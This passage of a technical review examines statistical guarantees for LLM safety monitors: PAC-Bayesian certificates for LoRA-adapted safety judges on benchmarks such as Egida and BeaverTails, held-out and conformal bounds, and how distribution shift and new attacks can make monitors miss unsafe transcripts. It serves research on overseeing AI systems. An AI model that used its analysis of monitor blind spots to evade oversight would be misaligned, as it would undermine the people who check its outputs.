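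The smaller adaptors make more mistakes. An earlier version of the work, *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Safety Monitoring* (2026), listed by ICML, describes the performance loss from high compression as minimal, but the tables in the later version show a larger loss. Compared with ordinary LoRA, LoRA-GT raised the test error by about 2 to 7 percentage points on BeaverTails and 3 to 9 on Egida. For the smallest Llama judge on Aegis, the error rose from 11.8% to 28.2%. These differences slightly overstate the loss, because the LoRA figures come from the settings with the lowest test error. Even so, an overseer who had seen both sets of test results might well prefer the judge without a certificate.

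If the company's adaptor had a 96-bit description and a training error of 2% on 10,000 transcripts, its certificate would be 4.3%. At the same training error, the 3,426-bit update from the earlier reinforcement-learning experiments gave a certificate of 27%. But no LoRA-GT judge came near a 2% error on these benchmarks. With a training error of 15%, the company's 96-bit adaptor would have a certificate of 20%.

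### Two bits or four

Coarser rounding shortens the file but changes the judge. For the 8B Llama judge with u = 1, using 4 bits per number instead of 2 lengthens the file from 80 to 144 bits. At a training error of 15%, the longer file raises the certificate from 33.5% to 39.8% on Egida, but only from 15.8% to 16.0% on BeaverTails.

Using 2 bits increases the training error. With only the levels −1, 0 and 1 and a scale large enough to avoid clipping, every number smaller than a third of the largest one becomes zero. Lamb and colleagues therefore search for a smaller scale, which keeps more of these numbers from becoming zero but clips the largest. Across 60 adaptors of different sizes on the four benchmarks, the search cut the average increase in training error at 2 bits from 12.5 to 6.5 percentage points. At 4 bits, the average increase was 0.4 points.

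On average, 2 bits gave lower certificates on the two small benchmarks and 4 bits did on the two large ones, so the better choice depends on the amount of data.

### Comparison with judges that need no training

A risk certificate of 36% should be compared with a predictor that always gives the more common verdict, rather than with a coin toss. That predictor's risk equals the share of the rarer class. Lamb and colleagues do not report what share of each benchmark is unsafe, so it is unclear whether their certificates beat it. The best Egida certificate does so only if each class makes up more than 36% of the examples. For the best BeaverTails certificate, the threshold is 16.9%.

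Their second loss function, the Brier loss, is the squared difference between the judge's stated probability that a case is unsafe and the true label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). A judge that always answers 0.5 has a Brier risk of exactly 0.25, whatever the class shares, so it provides a fixed baseline for comparison. A better constant answer is the base rate of unsafe cases, p, which has a risk of p(1 − p). The last column gives the smallest share of the rarer class at which the certificates would beat that answer.

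| Benchmark | LoRA-GT, Brier certificates | Share of the rarer class needed |
|---|---|---|
| Egida | 0.307–0.337 | None is enough |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.217–0.267 | 32% for the lowest, none for the highest |
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.142–0.224 | 17–34% |
| BeaverTails | 0.129–0.160 | 15–20% |

All five Egida certificates are above 0.25, the Brier loss of always answering 0.5, so they do not rule out that the judge's probabilities are worse than that constant answer. They are below the maximum Brier loss of 1, so they are not vacuous, but they are uninformative. On Aegis and BeaverTails, all the certificates are below 0.25.

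Lamb and colleagues present the Brier certificates as guarantees for calibration too, meaning the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. The Brier risk limits the average squared gap between the two, but even the lowest certificate, 0.129, allows a typical gap of 36 percentage points (the square root of 0.129). That is too large for an overseer who wants to set an alarm threshold by probability.

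Lamb and colleagues do not report the risk of the unadapted judge, which is another natural comparison. If its developers did not train it on the benchmark, it counts as a predictor fixed in advance, and the simple binary-kl bound applies to it with no description-length term. On Egida, an unadapted judge that got about 250 of the 792 examples wrong would have a certificate of 36%, as good as that of the best adapted judge. The adaptor therefore improves the guarantee only if the unadapted judge errs on more than about 32% of these examples. That seems a high error rate for a model built for the task, although Egida consists of jailbreak attempts. On BeaverTails, the threshold is 16.7%, so the adaptor has a better chance of improving the guarantee there.

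### Missed unsafe responses

The certificates limit the average error over safe and unsafe cases together. If half the BeaverTails examples were unsafe, the judge could miss up to 34% of the unsafe ones and still meet the best certificate, 16.9%. On Egida, the corresponding limit would be 72%.

The same description could support a separate certificate for missed detections, because the code length does not depend on which examples the engineers evaluate. Suppose half of each sample is unsafe and a judge with a 96-bit description misses 15% of the unsafe cases. Its certified missed-detection rate would be about 45% on Egida and 16.2% on BeaverTails. Lamb and colleagues do not compute such certificates, though doing so would require only the counts of each kind of error.

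If 1% of the company's transcripts are unsafe, a judge that misclassifies 16% of the safe ones and 16% of the unsafe ones raises about 19 false alarms for every correct alarm.

### Whether ordinary LoRA can have a useful bound

*The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo's 2026 doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, reports PAC-Bayesian bounds for ordinary LoRA that are non-vacuous only when each token counts as a case. This seems to contradict Lamb and colleagues. The thesis uses a Gaussian prior and posterior instead of a code, and it bounds next-token loss instead of a judge's errors. The models are LLaMA 2 versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, fine-tuned at rank 16 on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with answers. Guo divides the loss by that of uniform guessing, so a bound of 1 or more is vacuous because it guarantees nothing better than guessing. The bounds are 1.148,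 1.117 and 1.071 when each document counts as a case, and 0.918, 0.873 and 0.822 when each token does.

The derivation does not support these numbers. The proof sets the prior's variance to the squared length of the trained adaptor divided by its number of weights. The prior therefore depends on the training sample, which violates the theorem's assumptions. This mistake alone would be easy to fix, since Guo could choose the variance from a grid fixed in advance and account for the choice with a union bound.

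The size of the divergence is a more serious problem. With that variance, the distance term in the Gaussian formula, ‖m − m₀‖²/(2σ²), equals half a nat per weight for any adaptor. The 7B model's adaptor has 8.4 million weights, so the divergence is at least 4.2 million nats. For 52,000 documents, the margin in the square-root form is therefore at least 6.4, but the reported bound exceeds the training loss by only 0.30. To match the token version's margin of 0.071, Alpaca would have to contain about 420 million tokens, or 8,000 for each instruction and its answer. The experiments may have used a different prior from the proof, in which case the proof does not cover them.

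Other figures in the thesis also fail a simple check. For rank r = 16, matrix dimensions d and k that add up to 8,192, and N = 2,000 documents, Guo gives √(r(d + k)/N) as about 0.18, but it is 8.1. The 7B model's reported training loss is 0.847 of the loss from uniform guessing, which would mean that the model predicts text far worse than the heavily compressed GPT-2 described earlier. These bounds therefore provide no evidence that ordinary LoRA can be certified.

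Lamb and colleagues show that their codes for LoRA are too long to give a non-vacuous bound with samples of up to 300,000 examples, but they don't show that LoRA can't be compressed enough. Zhu and colleagues, who certified the fine-tuned Qwen model discussed earlier, also used TinyLoRA, and they likewise state that a non-vacuous compression bound requires far more compression than standard LoRA provides. With far more data, the earlier GPT-2 experiments on OpenWebText obtained a non-vacuous bound on next-token loss from LoRA alone, although it was looser than SubLoRA's.

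A Gaussian posterior might also do better than a code, because it does not have to specify every weight exactly. In the 2017 experiments on handwritten digits, the divergence was only about 0.011 nats per weight. If a Gibbs predictor built from the smallest Llama judge's 700,000 LoRA weights had the same divergence per weight and erred on 15% of the BeaverTails examples, its certificate would be about 24%. The calculation is hypothetical because it assumes the judge tolerates as much noise in its weights as the digit classifier did.

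### VeriBound and judges of reasoning steps

A process reward model is a judge that assesses the individual steps of a language model's reasoning rather than its final answer. Because human labels for single steps are expensive, the FOVER method trains these models on problems in formal logic and theorem proving, where software can check each step. Its developers found that the trained models also became better at spotting errors in ordinary mathematics and in questions written in plain language. *VeriBound* (Rahman and Alsharari, 2026) offers a PAC-Bayesian bound to explain this transfer.

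Their theorem limits the risk on the new tasks by the sum

r(Q) + ε + D + 2DL + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(4√m/δ)) / 2m ) + 2C.

Here m is the number of labelled steps, and ε is the probability that the checking software gives a wrong label. D is the total variation distance between the distributions of training steps and new steps, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of steps. L measures how sharply the model's output can change, and C measures the complexity of the class of models. None of these terms can be negative.

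The proof fails because D compares the steps but not their correct labels. Rahman and Alsharari let the correct label depend on the task as well as the step, so the line "therefore x = 2" may be right in one problem and wrong in another. Suppose the training and test distributions contain exactly the same steps, but every correct label is reversed. Then D is zero, and a judge that makes no errors in training is wrong on every test case. Yet the claimed bound is close to zero when there are many examples and the class of models is simple.

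Defining D over steps and labels together would repair this. But the total variation distance is 1 when an observer can always tell which distribution a step came from, and formal logic is easy to distinguish from a question in plain English, so the repaired bound would be close to vacuous for the kind of transfer it is meant to explain. The theorem also treats steps as independent draws, although the steps within one chain of reasoning build on each other. Treating a whole chain as one case, as Farid and colleagues do with robot rollouts, would avoid that problem.

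The experimental results do not match the theorem either. Rahman and Alsharari report a bound of 0.252 for a distance D of 0.30, but D is one of the terms in the sum, so the bound must be at least 0.30. They also report that leaving out individual terms increases the gap between the bound and the measured error, although removing a non-negative term can only lower the bound. Without a valid derivation or consistent numbers, VeriBound does not provide a certificate for process reward models.

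## Comparison with testing on held-out data

With the PAC-Bayesian theorem, engineers can train and certify a monitor on the same examples. The older method is to keep some labelled examples out of training and count the monitor's errors on them. An overseer who only wants an upper limit on the error rate should prefer whichever method gives the smaller one from the same number of labels.

### The exact bound for a test set

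For held-out data, Langford recommends the exact binomial calculation that gave the limits for the robot trials. The bound is the largest risk at which the probability of seeing the observed number of errors or fewer is at least δ. This is called the Clopper-Pearson bound, after a 1934 paper.

The binary-kl bound is a slightly looser approximation to the exact bound. For 200 errors in 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the exact bound is 2.25% and the binary-kl bound is 2.36%. The difference is larger in small tests. For one error in ten cases, the bounds are 39% and 46% respectively. Langford calls the exact bound essentially perfectly tight because its failure rate is only slightly below δ, unless the risk is very low.

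Langford compared the test-set bound with the common practice of reporting the test error plus or minus two standard deviations. On decision trees trained on a range of public data sets, the two-standard-deviation intervals sometimes extended below 0 or above 1. When a tree made no test errors, the interval had zero width, which wrongly implies certainty that the tree is perfect. Langford concludes that researchers should report the test-set bound instead. He claims only that bounds computed on training data can sometimes motivate learning algorithms.

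### How many held-out cases match a certificate

Both methods limit the binary kl between the observed error and the risk. If the observed error is the same, n₂ held-out cases and n training cases give equal bounds when

n₂/n = ln(1/δ) / ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ).

The table applies this to the company's 10,000 transcripts, with an observed error of 2% and δ = 0.05.

| KL(Q‖P) in nats | Certificate from all 10,000 | Held-out transcripts that give the same bound |
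|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6% | 3,612 |
| 5 | 2.8% | 2,254 |
| 50 | 3.9% | 514 |
| 500 | 9.9% | 59 |

At 50 nats, the certificate is better than a test on 514 transcripts only if the monitor learns noticeably more from 10,000 transcripts than from 9,486, or if its training error is well below its error on new cases. Developers usually hold out more than this, 10 to 35% of their data according to Picard-Weibel and colleagues. If the company holds out 1,000 transcripts and the monitor errs on 20 of them, the exact bound is 2.9%. With 28 errors it would be 3.8%, still below the certificate.

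Testing has a larger advantage for missed detections. With 100 unsafe transcripts, no misses and a divergence of 50 nats, the PAC-Bayesian limit on the missed-detection rate was 43%. If the engineers instead train the monitor on half of those transcripts and test it on the other 50, the limit is 5.8% when it misses none. Even if it missed 15, the limit would be just under 43%.

### Thirty labelled examples

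Withholding data for a test should hurt most when there is very little data. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* compares the two methods with about 30 examples. Suppose a monitor makes no errors. A test on 10 of the 30 examples gives a bound of 26%, and the kl form on all 30 gives a tighter bound if the divergence is below 3.6 nats. If the test uses 15 examples, the divergence must be below 0.6 nats.

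The experiments used artificial classification tasks with a single input feature. These tasks were simple enough for the researchers to learn the prior and the form of the bound from many similar tasks, choosing both to make the bound as small as possible. Few engineers could find a prior so well suited to their problem. Even so, the PAC-Bayesian bounds were competitive with test-set bounds based on the Chernoff inequality, but the sharpest test-set bounds gave better guarantees. These tasks are much simpler than judging conversations, but the results show that a well-chosen prior does not guarantee an advantage over testing, even when there are very few examples.

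### Trained priors and held-out tests

García-Pérez and colleagues objected that a data-dependent prior brings the PAC-Bayesian method close to a held-out test. If the posterior stays equal to the prior, the second part of the data, on which the engineers evaluate the bound, serves as a test set. But the theorem still adds ln(2√n₂) to the numerator.

Suppose the second part has 5,000 transcripts and the prior errs on 2% of them. The exact test bound is 2.4%, the binary-kl test bound is 2.5% and the PAC-Bayesian certificate is 2.9%. Further training on the second part can lower the certificate, but the reduction in error must outweigh the extra terms. If training moves the posterior 5 nats from the prior, it must cut the error from 2% to about 1.5% for the certificate to match the 2.5% binary-kl test bound.

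Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared test bounds with PAC-Bayesian certificates using published results for image classifiers with trained priors. The test bound was tighter in 13 of 14 cases. They call such experiments "an unduly complex way to get test bounds".

### The Egida judges

Each of Lamb and colleagues' safety judges has both a certificate and a test result, so the two can be compared directly. Egida has 196 test examples, and the published errors on them all match multiples of 1/196 after rounding, so they give the number of mistakes. An error of 0.087, for example, is 17 mistakes. The table gives exact 95% bounds calculated from these counts.

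| Judge | Test errors | PAC-Bayesian certificate | Held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, lowest test error | 17 of 196 | 100% | 12.7% |
| LoRA-GT, lowest certificate | 31 of 196 | 36.0% | 20.7% |

The 12.7% needs a correction because, for ordinary LoRA, Lamb and colleagues report the lowest test error among six configurations. A union bound over the six raises the figure to 14.7%. If the overseer also picks the best of the five judges, there are 30 candidates and the bound is 16.2%. The small LoRA-GT adaptor needs no such correction if the overseer chooses it by its certificate, which does not depend on the test examples.

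Testing therefore gives the ordinary LoRA judge, for which the PAC-Bayesian method gives no guarantee, a much better guarantee than the best certificate gives for any judge. The comparison slightly favours testing because the test used 196 extra labels, but using those labels for the certificate would improve it only slightly. With a 96-bit description and 16% training error, the certificate falls from 36.4% with 792 examples to 34.0% with all 988.

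Lamb and colleagues also compared the two methods while varying the share of training data held out, from 0.1% to 50%. When the share was very small, the PAC-Bayesian certificates were tighter, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. Held-out bounds became tighter than the certificates at a share of about 10% on those two benchmarks and 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

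Stating test sizes as percentages of a benchmark makes testing seem to need more data than it does. Ten per cent of Egida is 79 examples, 10% of OpenAI Moderation is 134, and 1% of Aegis is 290. But 0.1% of Egida is less than one example, so any certificate would be better than a test of that size. Lamb and colleagues conclude that a competitive test on the small benchmarks requires a substantial share of the data, but the share is substantial only because those benchmarks are so small. A company that needs 79 more labelled examples can often obtain them.

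### When every label is needed for training

The main argument for PAC-Bayesian certificates is that engineers can train the monitor on all the labelled data. This matters when the error rate is still falling steeply as labels are added, and when more labels are hard to get, as with rare kinds of attack that take an expert to recognise.

Setting data aside matters less when engineers adapt a judge that already works well. Lamb and colleagues trained one set of adaptors on 90% of the data, used the rest to choose among them, and compared the result with adaptors trained on all the data and chosen by certificate. The average test error was 20.9% for the first group and 21.7% for the second. The selection rules differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training on less data, but there is no sign that holding out 10% did much harm.

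The engineers can also test first and then retrain on all the data. The test result does not cover the retrained monitor, but with many unlabelled transcripts, the disagreement argument from Bazinet and colleagues can extend the result to it. Suppose the tested monitor has a risk bound of 2.9% and the two monitors disagree on 500 of 100,000 unlabelled transcripts. The retrained monitor's risk is then at most about 3.4%, and the probability that this bound fails is at most 10%.

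Cross-validation trains several monitors and tests each on a different part of the data. It seems to offer the same benefit, but Langford noted in 2005 that only weak general guarantees were known for some variants of it.

*Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds* (Langford, 2002) gives a theorem for combining any bound based on training data with any bound based on test data. A simpler way is to compute each bound with δ/2 and report the lower one. In the example with 20 errors in 1,000 held-out transcripts, this raises the test bound only from 2.9% to 3.1%, and the company can still use the certificate from the training data if that is lower.

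### Selecting by certificate or by validation error

Engineers can also use certificates to choose among monitors without a separate validation set. Lamb and colleagues tested this with the smallest Llama judge and nine LoRA-GT configurations. They selected a configuration twice, once by the lowest certificate and once by the fewest errors on the held-out 10%, then computed PAC-Bayesian certificates for both choices.

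| Benchmark | Test error, chosen by certificate | Test error, chosen by validation | Certificate, chosen by certificate | Certificate, chosen by validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 20.4% | 16.8% | 39.4% | 56.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 16.4% | 17.0% | 29.7% | 36.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28.7% | 28.4% | 31.6% | 32.6% |
| BeaverTails | 21.3% | 21.5% | 22.6% | 22.7% |

Lamb and colleagues emphasise that selection by certificate gives tighter guarantees on every benchmark. This is close to true by construction, since that rule selects for the lowest certificate. The test errors are more informative, and they are nearly equal on three benchmarks. This supports using certificates for selection when no validation data are available.

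On Egida, the judge selected by validation made 33 errors on the 196 test cases, and the judge selected by certificate made 40. The difference is small enough to be chance, but the second judge has a much better certificate than the first. With few examples, the certificate depends so heavily on description length that a worse judge can get a better one. The exact held-out bounds from the test cases are 21.9% for the first judge and 25.7% for the second.

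### Conformal prediction and learn then test

A held-out bound applies to a finished monitor, but engineers often have a monitor that outputs a score and still need to choose the alarm threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold using held-out cases, called the calibration set.

Suppose the company has 100 unsafe transcripts that were not used in training, and it wants to miss at most 10% of unsafe transcripts. The engineers score each transcript with the monitor and set the threshold at the tenth-lowest score, so the monitor misses the nine that score below it. If a new unsafe transcript comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, ignoring ties. The monitor misses the new transcript if its score is among the ten lowest, which happens with probability 10/101, or 9.9%. This argument requires only that every order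 of the transcripts is equally likely, a condition called exchangeability, which is weaker than i.i.d. sampling.

The 9.9% is an average over both calibration sets and new transcripts. For a particular calibration set, the true missed-detection rate exceeds 10% whenever nine or fewer of the 100 scores fall in the lowest tenth of the distribution. By the binomial formula, this happens for 45% of calibration sets.

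Farid and colleagues illustrate this difference with the same toy problem that showed how an optimal monitor may never warn. They applied conformal prediction with a target error of 5% to many training sets. The average error met the target, but error rates varied so much between predictors that many exceeded it. A designer with a single data set therefore has no assurance that the resulting predictor meets the target. With a PAC-Bayesian bound, the designer can make such failures as rare as desired by lowering δ.

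This criticism is correct for the average guarantee. A high-probability guarantee is computationally tractable for a single threshold chosen from held-out scores, although Farid and colleagues describe a version of conformal prediction with such guarantees as intractable except in very simple settings. If the engineers use the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest, the true missed-detection rate exceeds 10% only when at most four of the 100 scores fall in the lowest tenth of their distribution, which happens for 2.4% of calibration sets. The calculation uses only the ranking of the scores, so it works for a monitor of any size. The lower threshold causes more false alarms. The claim of intractability may still hold for versions of conformal prediction that refit the predictor for each new case.

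Farid and colleagues also point out that conformal prediction needs fewer samples, because its guarantee approaches the target at a rate of 1/n instead of 1/√n. The rate is faster because the guarantee averages over calibration sets. With 10,000 unsafe transcripts and a target of 10%, a guarantee that holds on average allows 999 misses in the calibration set, while one that holds with 95% probability allows about 950.

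Learn then test, a method by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, provides high-probability guarantees for a wider range of choices. The engineers fix a list of candidate settings in advance, such as 20 thresholds. For each setting, they test the hypothesis that its risk is above the target, and they keep the setting only if they can reject this hypothesis using the calibration data. A correction for the number of tests ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting they keep meets the target. With 100 unsafe transcripts, a target of 10% and a union bound over 20 thresholds, they keep a threshold only if it misses at most two transcripts. If they instead test the thresholds in a fixed order, starting with the most cautious, and stop at the first one that fails, they can use the full δ for each test and allow up to four misses.

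The methods differ in how much of the monitor the engineers must fix before seeing the certified sample:

| Method | Fixed in advance | Chosen with the sample | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out bound | The whole monitor | Nothing | High probability over samples |
| Conformal prediction, standard form | The scoring model | The threshold | Average over samples |
| Learn then test | The scoring model and a list of settings | The setting | High probability over samples |
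| PAC-Bayesian bound | The prior | The whole posterior | High probability over samples |

The PAC-Bayesian theorem allows the most freedom, but its divergence term loosens the bound. An overseer who only needs to adjust a threshold has no reason to accept a looser bound.

### Exact bounds for harmful outputs

The same binomial calculation applies to the monitored model itself. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) bound the probability that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. They sample many answers, have an oracle label each one as harmful or harmless, and compute the Clopper-Pearson interval. Engineers generate these answers themselves, so they can make the samples independent, which they can't do with conversations collected from users.

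The method needs many answers when harms are rare. In one example, the model gave no harmful answers at a sampling temperature of 0.7, so the lower bound was zero. At a temperature of 1.0, which makes the sampling more random, it gave four harmful answers. To show with the 99% interval that the probability of a harmful answer is below one in a million, the engineers would need about 5.3 million answers, none of them harmful.

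For the lower bound, Nazeri and colleagues developed an algorithm that searches for harmful answers instead of waiting for them to occur. It steers the model towards harmful text, then adds up the probabilities that the unsteered model assigns to the harmful answers found. Because the sum counts only some of the harmful answers, it cannot exceed the true probability of a harmful answer. The algorithm can therefore prove that a model is unsafe on a prompt, but not that it is safe.

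All these bounds depend on the oracle, which may be a trained classifier. If the oracle misses harmful answers, the upper bound covers only the harms it detects. The bounds also apply to one prompt at a time, whereas a monitor's risk is an average over all the prompts it will receive.

### What remains for PAC-Bayesian bounds

The blog post *The State of Tight Bounds* lists three reasons for wanting an error bound: to judge how well a predictor will work, to understand learning, and to design learning algorithms. A held-out test is usually better for judging a finished monitor. PAC-Bayesian bounds are more useful for the other two purposes.

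Farid and colleagues used their PAC-Bayesian bound as a training objective for failure predictors. Engineers can do the same and still get the final guarantee from a held-out test. That guarantee holds even if the PAC-Bayesian bound is large or invalid.

Certificates are also useful for choosing among many candidates, because the theorem covers all posteriors at once. A test set becomes less useful each time engineers use it to make a choice, as the increase from 12.7% to 16.2% for the Egida judges shows. The engineers could instead choose a monitor by its certificate and use the test set only once, on that monitor. On Egida, however, they would then have rejected the LoRA judges with the lowest test errors.

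Lamb and colleagues note that a held-out bound gives the same guarantee to a thousand-bit adaptor and a million-bit adaptor with equal test errors. They consider this a limitation, because such a bound cannot show how generalisation depends on complexity. It is an advantage for an overseer who wants to know the judge's error rate, since the adaptor's length has no effect on how often the judge is wrong once the test error is known.

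They also observe that certificates get tighter as descriptions get shorter. But description length is one of the terms in the certificate, so this pattern would appear even if simpler judges were no better at generalising. To find out whether they are, researchers would have to compare the gap between training and test error across adaptors with different description lengths. The test errors alone do not suggest that simpler judges are more accurate, because ordinary LoRA had the longest descriptions and the lowest test errors on all four benchmarks.

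## Monitors in use: changed conditions, dependent data and wrong labels

PAC-Bayesian certificates and held-out bounds both assume that the labelled cases are drawn independently from the distribution the monitor will be used on. Both also measure errors against the labels, which are assumed to be correct. Each of these assumptions can fail once the monitor is in use.

Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) call the distribution of inputs in use the "operational profile" in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*. The company's profile changes with each new version of the assistant or its system prompt, when conversations get longer, and when new users arrive.

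### How much a shift can add to the risk

Let D be the old distribution of labelled cases and D′ the new one. A fixed monitor errs on some set of cases A, so its old risk R is D(A) and its new risk R′ is D′(A). These differ by at most the total variation distance TV(D, D′), the largest such difference over all sets of cases, which gives

R′ ≤ R + TV(D, D′).

Without further assumptions, this cannot be improved, because all the new probability may fall on cases that the monitor gets wrong.

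The best certificate Lamb and colleagues obtained for a safety judge was about 0.17. The table adds the distance to this figure. The middle column expresses the distance as the accuracy with which the best possible observer could guess whether a single case is old or new, when both are equally likely.

| Total variation distance | Best accuracy at telling old from new | Limit on the new risk |
|---|---|---|
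| 0 | 50% | 0.17 |
| 0.05 | 52.5% | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 55% | 0.27 |
| 0.33 | 66.5% | 0.50 |
| 0.83 | 91.5% | 1.00 |

At a distance of 0.33, the bound guarantees nothing better than a coin toss, although an observer guessing where each case came from would still be wrong a third of the time. Sets of texts can easily be further apart than this. If the old assistant opened 10% of its answers with an apology and the new one opens 70% that way, the distance is at least 0.6 and the limit is at least 0.77, even if apologies have no effect on the monitor's accuracy.

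Engineers also cannot show that the distance is small by comparing samples of long texts, because almost every text in both samples is unique. They can only find a lower bound on the distance, which can show that the shifted certificate is useless but not that it is good. For example, if a classifier trained to separate old from new transcripts is right 75% of the time, the distance is at least 0.5.

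The bound is more helpful when engineers know what has changed. If 10% of the traffic comes from a new feature and the rest is unchanged, the risk is at most 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1, or 25.3%.

Even a small distance can greatly increase the missed-detection rate. Suppose that 1% of transcripts are unsafe and the monitor misses 10% of them. A new attack then makes up 1% of the traffic, and the monitor misses it every time. The overall risk rises by at most one percentage point, but the missed-detection rate rises from 10% to 55%.

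New labels solve the problem more directly. Lamb and colleagues do not study distribution shift, but point out that recomputing a certificate for an existing judge takes only one pass over a labelled sample from the new distribution. If the engineers do not retrain the judge on that sample, the sample is held-out data, so they can use the exact binomial bound, which does not depend on the judge's description length. If the judge makes 34 errors on 200 new cases, an error rate of 17%, the bound is 22%. To get the same figure from the old certificate, the engineers would have to know that the distance between the old and new distributions is at most 0.05.

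### Domain adaptation without new labels

New transcripts are plentiful, but few are labelled. Domain adaptation studies predictors that learn from labelled data in one distribution, the source, and must work in another, the target. An earlier theorem by Ben-David and colleagues bounds a predictor's target risk by its source risk plus two terms. The first is the largest difference between source and target in how often two predictors disagree, over all pairs in the class. The second is the lowest combined error that any single predictor achieves on both distributions.

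Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, replace the largest change with an average over the posterior, which is never larger. They start from an identity. Draw two monitors independently from the posterior. Let d be the probability that they disagree on a case and e the probability that both are wrong. With two possible verdicts, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong. By symmetry, the first is the wrong one half of the time, so the Gibbs risk is

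R(Q) = d/2 + e.

Comparing the two sides of a shift gives their first bound:

R_T(Q) ≤ R_S(Q) + ½·|d_T − d_S| + |e_T − e_S|,

where S marks the source and T the target. The theorem from the earlier sections bounds the source risk. Engineers can estimate both disagreement rates from unlabelled transcripts. But they cannot estimate e_T without labels from the target, because nobody knows when two monitors that agree are both wrong. Germain and colleagues acknowledge this and assume in practice that the last term is small enough to neglect. That may be reasonable when the aim is to train a better classifier, as theirs was, but a certificate that omits the term is not an upper bound.

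The omitted term matters most when all the monitors make the same mistake. Suppose a new attack makes up 20% of the traffic, every monitor in the posterior classifies it as safe, and the other 80% is unchanged.

| | Old transcripts | New transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, d | 4% | 3.2% |
| Both wrong, e | 2% | 21.6% |
| Gibbs risk, d/2 + e | 4% | 23.2% |

The disagreement rate falls because the monitors all agree on the attack. The terms the engineers can estimate add up to 4.4%, but the real risk is 23.2%.

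If a posterior puts all its weight on one monitor, and that monitor always gives the same verdict on a given case, the disagreement d is zero and e is the risk. The bound then reduces to R_T ≤ R_S + |R_T − R_S|, which is true of any two numbers. Domain adaptation of this kind therefore adds nothing to the certificates for single safety judges.

The second bound avoids the difference between joint errors. Its simplest version is

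R_T(Q) ≤ ½·d_T + β·e_S + η,

where β is the largest factor by which any kind of case has become more common, and η covers cases that could not have occurred in the source at all. In the example, β is 0.8 and η is 20%, so the bound is 1.6% + 1.6% + 20% = 23.2%, exactly the true risk. If instead all the new transcripts are of old kinds, none more than three times as common as before, and the monitors disagree on 10% of them, the limit is 5% + 6% = 11%.

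The difficulty is again that engineers do not know β or η. The factor β compares joint probabilities of transcripts and their correct labels. It can be computed from the transcripts alone only if the correct verdict on a given transcript has not changed, and even then the ratio of two probabilities for a long text is hard to estimate. To bound η, engineers need to know what share of the traffic is unlike anything in the old distribution, and a new attack conceals that share.

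### A violated certificate as an alarm

A certificate can help to detect a shift even if it no longer holds afterwards. In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) train a robot's control policy with a PAC-Bayesian certificate on its expected cost, such as its failure rate, and then monitor its costs in use. If the costs exceed the certified bound by more than chance allows, conditions have become harder.

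Let C be the certificate, with failure probability δ, and let c be the average cost over n new runs. By Hoeffding's inequality, the new expected cost is at least c − √(ln(1/δ′)/2n) with probability at least 1 − δ′. The alarm goes off if

c − √( ln(1/δ′) / 2n ) > C.

If both bounds hold, an alarm means that the new expected cost is above the old one, so the probability of a false alarm is at most δ + δ′. A matching test uses a lower bound on the old cost to check whether conditions are no worse than before. If neither test succeeds, the verdict is "unknown".

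This alarm ignores changes that do not affect performance. In one simulated setting, a drone flew among four randomly placed obstacles, and its expected cost was almost the same as in training. Two standard detectors based on the policy's outputs flagged 100% and 98.6% of the test sets as shifted, while the alarms based on the certificate flagged 0.1%. The certificate can also reveal changes that do not appear in the inputs. In real flights, a fan produced wind of up to about 5 metres per second, which the drone's depth images could not show. The alarm went off at full wind speed.

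In another experiment, a robot arm trained on 500 simulated mugs was certified to fail at most 10% of the time. When Farid and colleagues gave it bowls instead, the alarm went off after four attempts in simulation and three on the real arm. So few attempts can be enough because, at a failure rate of 10% or less, the chance of three failures in a row is at most one in a thousand. Smaller changes are harder to detect. In ten real flights among more tightly spaced obstacles, the evidence stayed below the alarm threshold.

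Farid and colleagues' guarantee against missed shifts limits only the probability that the detector declares a harmful shift harmless. An "unknown" verdict does not count as a miss, so a detector that always returned "unknown" would meet both guarantees.

Although those certificates covered control policies, the test works equally well for a monitor's errors. Suppose reviewers label 200 random new transcripts to test the company's Gibbs predictor, which has a 3.9% certificate. With δ′ = 0.05, the alarm goes off at 26 errors if the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, but at 14 if it uses an exact binomial test. A loose certificate delays the alarm further. If a judge has a true risk of 17.5% and a certificate of 36%, its error rate can double without exceeding the certificate. A held-out bound is often lower and can replace the certificate in the same test.

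A monitor's failures are also harder to detect than those of a robot, which can often measure its own. A drone's depth sensor records how close the drone came to an obstacle, but an unsafe transcript that the monitor has passed looks like any other passed transcript. Reviewers usually read flagged transcripts, where the only monitor errors they can find are false alarms. To estimate missed detections, they must also label a random sample of passed transcripts. If 1% of transcripts are unsafe and the monitor misses a tenth of them, a thousand passed transcripts contain only about one miss.

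### Many cases from one source

Steps in the same conversation share a user, a topic and often a mistake. Suppose the company labels 1,000 conversations of ten steps each, and the monitor's errors on any two steps in a conversation have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average error is then 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5 times as large as for independent steps, so the 10,000 steps estimate the risk about as precisely as 1,800 independent ones.

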